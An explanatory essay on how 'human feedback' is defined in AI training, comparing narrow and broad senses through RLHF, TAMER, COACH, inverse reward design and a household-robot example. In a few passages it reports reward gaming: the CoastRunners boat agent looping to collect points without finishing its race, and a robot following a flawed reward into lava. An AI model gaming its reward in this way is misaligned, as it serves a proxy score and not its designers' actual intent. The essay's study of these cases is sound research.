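# What counts as human feedback in training AI systems

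## What "human feedback" means in ordinary use and in training AI

In artificial intelligence research, human feedback is information that people supply to train a system, usually because nobody can write down a formula for what the system should do. The phrase became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make large language models follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. Robotics researchers and people who train game-playing programs also use the phrase, but not always with the same meaning.

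*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest in the video game Minecraft. Entrants would train agents (programs that act on their own in some environment) to do four tasks, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Each task came with a short English description and no scoring formula, and people would watch videos of the finished agents to judge which had done better. The organisers hoped to encourage methods they called "learning from human feedback". In a footnote to that phrase, they explained that they were using "feedback" "in a broader sense than the colloquial usage", to mean "any form of information about the designer's intent" and not just "corrective information about the agent's policy".

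The footnote distinguishes two senses of "human feedback." In the narrow sense, it is information a person gives about something the system has done, so that the system can be corrected. In the broad sense, it is any information about what the designer wants the system to do, whether or not the system has done anything yet.

Much training data is feedback in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The organisers also gave entrants recordings of people doing the four tasks. These are feedback in the broad sense because they contain a lot of information about what the designers wanted, but not in the narrow sense because they contain nothing about any agent's behaviour. Surveys classify such data differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) counts demonstrations (a person's examples of the wanted behaviour) as human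 feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats learning from demonstrations as separate from RLHF because it relies on examples "instead of feedback".

Did Shah and colleagues get the colloquial sense right, and which of the signals that researchers call feedback would still count under it?

### How training on human feedback works

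Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent receives an observation of the state of its surroundings, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. The policy is the rule that picks the action. A household robot's observations are camera images and sensor readings, and its actions are joint movements or larger moves such as going to a place or picking something up. A trajectory is one complete run, with all its states and actions in order. For a language model, the policy picks the next word and a trajectory is a whole answer.

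The training procedure also needs a measure of which trajectories are good. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes one, the reward function, which gives a number *r*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. The numbers add up along a trajectory:

*R* = *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + γ² *r*(*s*₃, *a*₃) + …

Here γ is a number, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy until its trajectories score as high as possible on average.

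Writing the reward function *r* is the hard part. Shah and colleagues recall an agent that trained on the score of a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. It found a loop where it could collect bonus items forever and never finished the race. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would look like for a robot that helps people around the house. Metz and colleagues write that there may be no true reward function where quality is a matter of taste and people's judgements may be inconsistent.

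RLHF replaces the handwritten reward function with a learned one. The policy produces some trajectories, and a person judges them, most often by picking the better of two. A program then fits a reward model, a function whose outputs match those judgements as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model. The new policy produces new trajectories, which a person can also judge, and the cycle repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues write that a designer fixes the objective in advance in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas in RLHF a person defines it and keeps refining it during training. They add that learning the reward model separately has a practical benefit, because the agent can keep training on trajectories that nobody has judged.

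The method is older than the name "RLHF", which Kaufmann and colleagues trace to papers from 2021 and 2022 that used it as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning". At first both names meant learning from relative judgements, such as which of two outputs is better. Metz and colleagues observe that these comparisons are now so common that many people treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include corrections, advice about actions, natural language and implicit signals. The meaning of "human feedback" has therefore broadened even among people who don't follow the BASALT footnote.

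### The tray and the rug

Metz and colleagues use the example of a household robot that has to learn its new owners' habits. A simpler robot is enough to test the word "feedback". It has to carry a tray of drinks from the kitchen to the front door, and a rug lies across the straight route. Crossing the rug takes four seconds and going around it takes seven, but the owner does not want drinks carried over the rug. The engineers who wrote the reward function had never seen the house. They gave the robot ten points for arriving, less one point for each second on the way. Crossing earns six points and going around earns three, so the trained policy crosses the rug. A five-point penalty for touching the rug would have made going around score higher, but nobody knew to include one.

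The owner, who plays the designer's role here, can teach the robot to avoid the rug in several ways. They can carry the tray around the rug themselves while the robot's cameras record the path. They can watch two clips of the robot, one crossing the rug and one going around it, and pick the better one. They can push the robot aside by hand as it heads for the rug. Or they can say "keep off the rug" before it moves.

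In ordinary use, picking the better clip is surely feedback. The push probably is too, although "correction" is the more natural word. Showing the path sounds like teaching. "Keep off the rug" is an instruction, and it would be odd for an owner who said it to a removal man at the door to claim to have given him feedback.

But if the owner says the same four words just after the robot has rolled across the rug, they do sound like feedback. They reveal exactly as much about what the owner wants as before. The only difference is that they now respond to something the robot did. This is an intuition about usage, and some speakers may use "feedback" more loosely, so it helps to look at how people outside machine learning have defined the word.

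### Definitions from engineering, teaching and dictionaries

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), feedback means steering a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". For example, an elevator may be held up on its way to the floor it was sent to, so the outside door must open only if the car is really there. Otherwise, a passenger could step into an empty shaft. Wiener contrasts this with the figures that dance on top of a music box. The machinery sends them a message, but nothing they have done affects what they do next. "Keep off the rug", said in advance, is also a one-way message.

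Wiener also distinguishes feedback that regulates a single movement from feedback that changes "whole policies of behavior", which may amount to learning. A push that shifts the robot's path only once regulates a movement. If the push also changes the policy, so that the robot goes around the rug tomorrow, Wiener would call that learning, which is what RLHF is meant to produce.

Many definitions reduce the engineering idea of feedback to output that returns as input. An Open University teaching text on Wiener objects that this leaves out the comparison with a target. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener uses the difference between the wanted motion and the actual motion as the new input. In the anti-aircraft gun described in Wiener's later book, a control element measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses that difference to give it an extra push. In 1983 the management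 scholar Arkalgud Ramaprasad similarly defined feedback as information about the gap between the actual level and the reference level of some quantity, but only if someone uses that information to alter the gap.

The gun's orders fix its target and a sensor measures its position, but the robot has no such target, because only the owner knows about the rug. When the owner calls a run bad, the robot's designers learn about both the run and the owner's standard at once. That may be partly why researchers move so easily from "information about what it did" to "information about what we want".

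In education, Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, define feedback as information from an agent "regarding aspects of one's performance or understanding". The agent may be a teacher, a classmate, a parent, a book or the learner's own experience. They call feedback a "consequence" of performance that "happens second", after the student has responded to initial instruction. They also describe a continuum between instruction and feedback. At one end, the two are clearly distinct. As a teacher adds more correction to the verdict, they merge, until the feedback becomes new instruction. An owner who watches the robot carry a tray across the rug, says "no, like this", and then carries the tray around the rug is giving both feedback and instruction.

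Hattie and Timperley write that effective feedback answers three questions for the learner: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next. They describe the answer to the first question as information about the *attainment* of goals, so it doesn't support the broad sense, which also counts information about the goals themselves. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) is more explicit and describes the answer as a comparison of the learner's actual status with a target status. A syllabus that a teacher hands out on the first day doesn't fit this description, because it states the goals without comparing any learner's status with them.

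General dictionaries agree with the teachers on the main point. The American Heritage Dictionary (2022) defines the everyday sense of *feedback* as the return of information about the result of a process or activity, with "evaluative response" as a gloss. Its example is asking students for feedback on a new curriculum. The Britannica Dictionary defines *feedback* as helpful information or criticism given to someone "to say what can be done to improve a performance, product, etc."

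These definitions were written for quite different purposes, but they overlap a good deal. They describe feedback as information about a performance, or at least about a product or result. The information returns to the performer or to whoever can change the performer. A curriculum cannot read comments, but the people who write it can, and a rater's choice between two clips reaches the robot through the training procedure. Someone can then use the information to close a gap between what happened and what should have happened. The dictionaries only imply this gap, with words like "evaluative" and "improve", while Ramaprasad makes it central to the definition.

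Picking the better clip of the robot meets all these conditions, and so does the push. The path that the owner walks in advance and the order "keep off the rug" before the first run do not, because there has been no performance for them to be about. So Shah and colleagues were right to call their usage broader than the colloquial one. The condition about returning to the performer also excludes some cases. In their contest, raters compared videos of finished agents and the organisers turned the verdicts into a ranking. The verdicts are information about performance, but as long as they serve only to rank the entries, they are closer to a final exam mark than to feedback. They would become feedback if an entrant trained on them.

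### Whether feedback has to help

Research on people gives a good reason not to assume that feedback closes a gap just because someone can use it to do so. The assumption is easy to make, and the Britannica editors' word "helpful" leans toward it.

In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled the experiments they could find on "feedback interventions", their term for giving people information about their performance on a task. By Hattie and Timperley's account, they included only studies that had a control group, measured performance, had at least ten participants and did not combine feedback with another treatment. That left 131 studies with 12,652 participants. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 65% of those who did not. But 32% of the effects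 were negative. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short account of their work, Kluger and DeNisi plot 607 comparisons, more than the 470 effects that Hattie and Timperley report, and find that performance fell in more than one third of cases.

Some of those falls may be due to chance, since small experiments scatter around the true effect and some will land below zero even where feedback helps a little. But chance probably doesn't explain them all. Wisniewski and colleagues later pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of education and found an average of 0.48 after removing extreme values, with 17% of all the effects negative. They estimated that more than 80% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies, and the rest from chance. Feedback that gave learners more information had much larger effects on average. Rewards and punishments, which carry little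 information about the task, had an average effect of 0.24. Feedback that said whether an answer was right and supplied the correct one averaged 0.46. The most informative kind, which also helped learners monitor their own work, averaged 0.99, though from only 42 effects.

Kluger and DeNisi suspect that feedback does harm when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as praise and destructive criticism both can. That explanation shouldn't be applied to robots, but the need to define feedback separately from its effects still applies. Kluger and DeNisi had to decide what counted as feedback before they could find out what it did. If they had counted only information that improved performance, feedback would have worked by definition, and they could not have discovered that it sometimes makes performance worse.

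Wiener's gun makes it hard to defend a stricter definition under which the failures were not feedback, just information that went wrong. If the extra push is too strong, the gun swings past its target, the mechanism pulls it back, and it may keep swinging wider until the system is unstable. Engineers call this too much feedback, not an absence of feedback. Even Ramaprasad's definition requires only that someone use the information to alter the gap in some way, and a gun that swings wider is altering it.

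Ramaprasad's requirement that someone actually use the information is more problematic. Hattie and Timperley agree with an older finding by the psychologist Raymond Kulhavy that learners may accept, modify or reject feedback, which implies that rejected feedback is still feedback. This matches everyday speech, in which people commonly complain that "they ignored my feedback." The condition that best fits ordinary usage is therefore a weak one, that someone could use the information to correct the performance, even if no one does or the correction fails.

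Suppose the owner pushes the robot away from the rug, but its control software treats the push as an accidental bump, compensates for it and drives across the rug anyway. On the weak condition, the push was still feedback because the owner was responding to what the robot was doing and the response reached its sensors, even though the engineers had given the robot no way to use it.

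## The narrow definition: information about what the system did

In the narrow sense, human feedback meets three conditions: it concerns something the system has done, the person gives it afterwards, and the person means it to change how the system behaves. These conditions usually hold together, but they are not equally important.

Requiring feedback to aim at a change in behavior is too strict. An owner who says "good" after the robot has gone around the rug wants it to carry on as before, and praise is surely feedback. It fits better to require only that the person means to influence what the system does next. Even that intention may be unnecessary. If the owner winces as the robot rolls over the rug, the wince carries much the same information as a complaint, and Metz and colleagues list facial expressions among the kinds of feedback that people give unintentionally. Most people would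 probably say that the robot got feedback from the wince, but not that the owner gave it any.

The timing condition adds nothing, because information about what a system has done can only come after the system has done it. Coming afterwards also isn't enough to make a remark feedback. If the owner watches the robot water the plants and then says "keep off the rug", the instruction comes after the watering but isn't about it.

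The remaining condition is that the signal must concern the system's behaviour. Only this condition separates feedback from instruction. A rough test is whether the person would have given a different signal if the system had behaved differently. "Keep off the rug" passes if the owner says it after the robot crosses the rug, because the owner would have kept quiet if the robot had gone around. It fails if the owner says it before the robot's first run. A bored rater who always picks the left-hand clip also fails, which seems right, since those choices carry no information about either clip.

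### Evaluative and instructive feedback

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who laid much of the groundwork for reinforcement learning, make a similar distinction between two kinds of feedback. Purely evaluative feedback measures how good the chosen action was, and it depends entirely on that action. Purely instructive feedback identifies the correct action, regardless of which action the learner took. Instructive feedback is the basis of supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples paired with correct answers, such as labeled photographs.

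Somebody may have labelled those photographs years before the program existed, so the labels cannot be about its behaviour. Sutton and Barto still call them feedback, so their technical term was already wider than the everyday word. In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) describes reinforcement learning as relying on "response-dependent feedback", and the qualifier would be redundant if all feedback depended on the learner's response. He also points out that a supervised program does receive something that depends on its output, namely the error, or the gap between its answer and the right one. But a computer calculates the error from the right answer, which is all the person supplies.

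The narrow definition covers all evaluative signals and any instructive ones that the system's behaviour prompted. If the robot crosses the rug and the owner says "no, go by the window", the words "go by the window" are instructive, because that route is the right one whatever the robot did. But the owner said them because the robot crossed the rug, and anyone would call them feedback.

The distinction also affects how a system has to learn. Suppose the robot has three routes to the front door: across the rug, around it by the bookcase, and around it by the window. The owner would give them 2, 5 and 9 marks out of ten. The robot starts with an estimate of zero for each route, happens to cross the rug first, and gets a 2. Crossing now has the highest estimate, so a robot that always picks the highest estimate will cross the rug forever. It can't tell from the 2 whether a better route exists.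 To find the best route, the robot must sometimes take one with a lower estimate, which researchers call exploration. If the owner's marks vary from day to day, it must try each route several times.

If the owner says "go by the window" after the first run, the robot can take the best route on its second run without exploring. But the instruction contains less information about the other routes. If a chair blocks the way by the window, a robot that has collected marks for all three routes will go by the bookcase, while the instructed robot has no basis for choosing between the bookcase and the rug.

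### TAMER: praise as a mark for the action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a system built on evaluative signals alone. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) contrasts this with advising an agent and with demonstrating a task to it. Of the three, only TAMER's kind of teaching has the person judge what the agent does when it acts by itself.

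The trainers' instructions explicitly limited feedback to what the agent had already done. People training an agent to play Tetris had to wait until a move was complete before judging it. Those training a simulated car to climb a hill read the instruction "Be careful not to give feedback for something that hasn't happened yet."

TAMER learns to predict the mark that the trainer would give to each action in each state. Whenever a mark arrives, the program moves its prediction towards that mark, and the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted mark. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards along the trajectory, but TAMER does not, which amounts to setting γ to zero in the formula for *R* given earlier. Knox and colleagues justify this by supposing that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action. In checkers, for example, a trainer may disapprove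 of a move because it will lead to trouble later, even though it loses no pieces now.

Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest prediction was usually enough, even though it resembles the mistake that trapped the robot on the rug, because a good trainer's disapproval drives the agent to explore. If the owner marks crossing the rug −3 instead of 2, its prediction falls below those of the untried routes, and the robot tries one of them. But if the owner mildly approves of the bookcase route, the robot will stay on it and never try the window. To avoid this, the instructions suggested that trainers disapprove more and approve less until they saw the action they wanted, and then reward it heavily. That works only if the trainer knows that a better action exists.

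Designers also have to interpret silence. TAMER changes nothing when the trainer presses no key, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. Metz and colleagues suggest that designers can sometimes treat silence as agreement when people are free to comment or not. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent any further.

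It is also hard to tell which action a mark refers to. The car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the key press fills 0.15 seconds of the 0.4-second window, so it gets 37.5% of the credit. An action from the last 0.15 seconds gets none. Researchers still use the idea. The agents in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of tone of voice, learned through TAMER with credit spread over recent actions.

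Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. An earlier program had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched over thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so TAMER's advantage was learning speed. A trainer's skill need not limit the agent. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes an experiment with a later version, Deep TAMER, in which the agent outperformed the people who had trained it.

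### COACH: praise as a comparison with past behaviour

TAMER treats a mark as depending only on the action and the situation. Knox and Stone already suspected this was wrong, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the suspicion in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward).

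For two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that avoided them by a needlessly long route, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the long route. Trainers who had seen the bad dog typically praised the first step, with a median mark of 24, while those who had seen the alright dog or the good dog typically punished it, with median marks of −23.5 and −18.

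The authors propose that people's marks resemble a quantity called the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. *V*(*s*) is the expected total if it follows its current policy from the start. The difference, *Q* − *V*, measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the owner's marks of 2, 5 and 9 are the values of *Q* for the three routes. While the robot nearly always crosses the rug, *V* is about 2, and going by the bookcase has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3. Once it nearly always goes by the window, *V* is about 9, and going by the bookcase has an advantage of about 5 − 9 = −4. The window route's advantage falls to about zero, so the praise fades as the robot learns.

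Their system, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), uses the person's signal in place of the advantage. In a simple form, each signal changes the policy like this:

θ ← θ + α *f* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, α is the step size, and *f* is the person's signal. The last term is the direction of change that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, and disapproval makes it less likely. TAMER learns to predict marks and then acts on the predictions, whereas COACH changes the policy directly.

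MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small wheeled robot. They first taught a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large mark. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward, it moved forward. That reward was smaller than the mark TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so the praise lowered the prediction, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the action.

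This example is more convincing than the wider comparison, in which COACH learned five behaviours and TAMER learned three, because a co-author did the training in that comparison and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit. The dog experiment doesn't fit the advantage perfectly either. A dog that always takes the long route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is about zero, yet the trainers punished it. People seem to judge a performance partly against what the learner usually does and partly against what they want.

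COACH did not fully solve the learning problem either. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that its basic update leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the signals equal the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can still behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

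### How a survey of RLHF draws the boundary

TAMER and COACH fit the narrow definition about as strictly as a system can, but they are marginal to what researchers now call RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss them as origins of the field and focus on methods that learn a reward model and don't need a person constantly present.

They also require people to give feedback in an "interactive, online manner", meaning during training. This excludes imitation learning, in which a system copies a person's examples, and pure inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward function that would explain such examples. Methods that begin with demonstrations and then refine the reward function interactively are still in scope.

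Later in the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues define a feedback type as a kind of interaction in which a human conveys "some information about their preferences". This is close to the broad sense. An owner who carries the tray around the rug in front of the robot's cameras conveys such information, arguably through an interaction, but the survey's scope criteria exclude learning from demonstrations alone.

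The two statements are compatible if the definition covers everything that could count as feedback and the criteria select the part the survey focuses on. This seems to be the intended reading, since the survey's chapter on feedback also covers "non-interactive types" that can give a reward model its starting point. But quoting only the definition gives a much wider idea of RLHF than the survey's scope supports.

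The "interactive and online" criterion does not match the narrow sense either, because it concerns when information arrives rather than what the information is about. Suppose the owner pauses the training halfway through and says "keep off the rug" because they have just remembered that it is new. The remark is interactive and arrives during training, but it isn't about anything the robot did, since the robot has never been near the rug. The owner might instead rate a hundred recorded runs and send the ratings to the engineers, who train a new policy on them a year later. Every rating is about something the robot did, but the process isn't online.

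### Observed and hypothetical behaviour

One of the nine dimensions in Metz and colleagues' taxonomy, "target actuality", comes closer. It distinguishes feedback about behaviour the person has observed from feedback about hypothetical behaviour. They count critiques, preferences and corrections as observed, and demonstrations, general rules and imagined examples as hypothetical. In their example of a household robot that has been mopping, "You made the carpet wet" refers to observed behaviour, and "you should walk around it" to hypothetical behaviour.

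The narrow and broad senses differ mainly on this dimension. The broad sense covers both kinds of target, while the narrow sense requires an observed one. The robot owner's acts divide as follows, with the order about the rug appearing twice because its timing matters. The intention categories also come from Metz and colleagues.

| What the owner does | Intention | Target | Feedback in the narrow sense? |
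|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the tray around the rug before the robot has tried | Instruct | Hypothetical | No |
| Picks the better of two clips of the robot | Evaluate | Observed | Yes |
| Pushes the robot aside as it heads for the rug | Instruct | Observed | Yes |
| Says "keep off the rug" before the first run | Describe | Hypothetical | No |
| Says "keep off the rug" just after a crossing | Describe | Both | Yes |

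The last column follows the target and not the intention. Instructing and describing appear on both sides of the line.

Metz and colleagues also define the distinction formally. An observed target is a trajectory that the agent's own policy produced, while a hypothetical target can be any trajectory or a general feature of states and actions. The owner can describe or demonstrate the route by the window at any time, but can't comment on how the robot takes that route until it does. Any signal limited to observed behaviour therefore requires exploration, which made evaluative feedback slow in the example of the three routes.

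The verbal and formal versions can conflict. If the owner watches a neighbour's robot cross a rug and complains, the owner has observed the behaviour, but their own robot's policy didn't produce it. The narrow sense follows the formal version, because the complaint is feedback on the neighbour's robot. For the owner's robot, it is only information about what the owner wants.

### A correction while the robot is moving

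The push is the hardest of these acts to classify because the owner makes it before the robot reaches the rug. If the behaviour being corrected is crossing the rug, the robot has not done it yet, so the push cannot be about something it did. If the behaviour is steering towards the rug, the robot has already started, and the owner is responding to that.

The second description is better. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so even a quick push is a reaction to something slightly earlier. The push also passes the earlier test, since the owner wouldn't have pushed a robot that was steering around the rug. What counts as "after" depends on how finely designers divide the behaviour, which varies. The Tetris trainers could wait for a complete move, but the car's trainers had to respond in the middle of a climb. Designers also allow for different delays. MacGlashan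 and colleagues set the allowance at about 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combines COACH with deep learning, reports success with just over one second.

A nervous owner might instead push the robot as it leaves the kitchen, before it has turned towards the rug or away from it. That push is an instruction, because it anticipates a mistake the robot may never make. If the engineers had programmed TAMER to treat a push as disapproval, it would attribute the disapproval to the robot's most recent actions, and the robot would learn that leaving the kitchen was bad. The rule against judging what hasn't happened yet prevents this kind of error.

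Even a well-timed push towards the window both expresses the owner's disapproval of the robot's heading and shows the robot where to go. Kaufmann and colleagues class improvements to an agent's behaviour as "co-generative", meaning that the person helps to produce the behaviour as well as judging it. A system like TAMER, which accepts only a number, could record the disapproval as −1, but that number would not show the robot which side of the rug to take. Engineers who train the robot to copy the path after the push would be treating that path as a demonstration. The push as a whole counts as feedback in the narrow sense because the robot's heading prompted it, but only the disapproval is information about what the robot did.

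## The broad definition: any evidence of what the designer wants

Under the broad definition, the path that the robot follows after the push is feedback because it is information about where the owner wants the robot to go. Shah and colleagues argue for using the word this widely in the passage that their footnote accompanies. A handwritten reward function is only evidence of what the designers want, and it may be wrong or incomplete, but training treats it as the "single source of truth" about what the agent should do in every possible situation. Demonstrations, comparisons and other signals from people are also evidence of what the designers want, so designers should use them too. The organisers call the methods for doing this "learning from human feedback", and they count a reward function as "just one type of feedback".

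### The boat and its score

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account of the boat that never finished its race. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more on average than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats.

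Shah and colleagues are right that the score worked as the only truth about the task during training, because the training used no other information about it. But Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the account, could call the circling a fault because they had an idea of the task that the score did not capture. Engineers who see a boat going in circles can change the reward function and train again. Their change would be feedback even in the narrow sense, since the circling prompted it.

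It also isn't always a mistake to treat a reward function as the truth. Shah and colleagues themselves list Go, Dota and StarCraft as games with a well-defined reward function. The rules of Go decide who has won, and they cover everything that matters to someone who only wants a program that wins at Go. The claim that a reward function is flawed evidence fits tasks like the waterfall picture or the tray of drinks, where people want more than they have written down.

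### Reading a reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how a robot could treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, so she writes a reward function for those kinds of ground. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it.

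The authors' solution is for the robot to consider what Alice might have wanted, given that she wrote her function for a world without lava. A function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in every place she had in mind. The robot should therefore treat them as equally likely, whichever one she actually wrote. The general assumption is that designers tend to pick reward functions that work well in the training environment:

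P(*r̃* | *r*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(β · average of *r*\*(ξ))

Here *r̃* is the reward function that the designer wrote, *r*\* is the one they intended, and *M* is the environment they were designing for. The average is over the trajectories ξ that a robot trained on *r̃* would take in *M*. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing *r̃*, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate *r*\*, given *r̃* and *M*.

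The experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written function literally often entered the lava. A robot that inferred a range of possible functions and planned for the worst of them mostly kept out, even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers per square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. All the methods did worse when the written function relied on a program that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

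None of these tests had study participants write a reward function. In the simpler versions a program picked one at random, and in the harder ones the researchers set the values. The results therefore show that the inference works if designers make the kind of errors the formula assumes, but not that they do make them. The paper lists studies with people, and designers who make systematic mistakes, as future work. It also acknowledges that a robot so wary of anything new would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

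CoastRunners exposes another difficulty, because the boat went wrong in the same game it trained on. If a program took the actual game as *M*, it would infer that the designers had probably chosen the score because it makes a boat circle a lagoon. To infer what they wanted, it would need the game as OpenAI's researchers pictured it, with points and progress going together, and nobody wrote that down. A reward function is therefore evidence only to someone who knows what its writer was imagining at the time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the robot knows the environment in which the reward function worked.

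### One formula for many signals

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides the best support for the claim that other human signals are also evidence of what the designer wants. It treats each signal as a choice. A person who compares two clips chooses one of them, a person who demonstrates a route in effect chooses it from all the routes they could have taken, and a person who gives an instruction chooses one sentence from those they could have said.

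Engineers who use the model have to specify two things. The choice set *C* contains the options the person had. The grounding ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence. For a comparison or a demonstration, ψ leaves the trajectory as it is. For "keep off the rug", ψ gives every trajectory that stays off the rug, all equally likely. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then:

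P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

The sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. If an option stands for several trajectories, *r* is their average reward. The formula makes better options more likely, but not certain. If β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average, and as little as possible beyond that.

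The robot begins with a probability P(*r*) for each reward function it considers possible. After the person picks *c*, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(*r* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *r*, *C*) · P(*r*)

When *C* contains only two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, the general formula becomes:

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = exp(β · *r*(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · *r*(ξ₁)) + exp(β · *r*(ξ₂))]

This is the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In their version, each item has a positive strength *v*, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability *v*₁ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂). Setting *v* = exp(β · *r*) turns one formula into the other. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With β = 1, a person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher and 88% of the time when it is two points higher. Shah and colleagues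 suggest the same formula to entrants who want to test their methods on simulated raters before paying real ones.

The model is still in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of signal, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and other signals. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) takes a related approach, treating many kinds of signal as rankings.

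### The rug in numbers

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their model with a robot that has to get past a rug, so the model is easy to try on the tray robot. Suppose the robot has only three possible trajectories: crossing the rug (A), going around it (B) and standing still in the kitchen (C). If the rug is harmless, the owner's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. If the robot must avoid the rug, they are 0, 2 and 1, since a tray that never arrives is better than one that crosses the rug. The robot starts by giving the two cases equal probability, and β is 1.

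Suppose the owner carries the tray along B. An owner who thought the rug harmless would do this with probability e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.24. An owner who wanted the rug avoided would do so with probability e² / (e⁰ + e² + e¹) = 0.67. The probability the robot assigns to "avoid" therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.24) = 0.73.

If the owner instead watches clips of A and B and picks B, the probability of that choice is 0.27 under "harmless" and 0.88 under "avoid", so belief in "avoid" rises to 0.77. The comparison is slightly stronger evidence than the demonstration here because it leaves out C, standing still. An owner who carries the tray along B has also rejected C, which counts a little in favour of "harmless" because standing still is a worse option if the rug is harmless.

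To interpret the instruction, the engineers have to guess what else the owner might have said. Suppose the alternatives were "take the shortest way", meaning A, and "stay", meaning C. "Keep off the rug" fits both B and C, so its reward is their average, which is 0.5 if the rug is harmless and 1.5 if it isn't. The owner would then give this instruction with probability 0.16 if the rug is harmless and 0.55 if it isn't, so the belief that it isn't harmless again rises to 0.77.

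| What the owner does | Options the robot assumes | Probability if harmless | Probability if "avoid" | Belief in "avoid" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the tray along B | A, B, C | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Picks the clip of B over the clip of A | A, B | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
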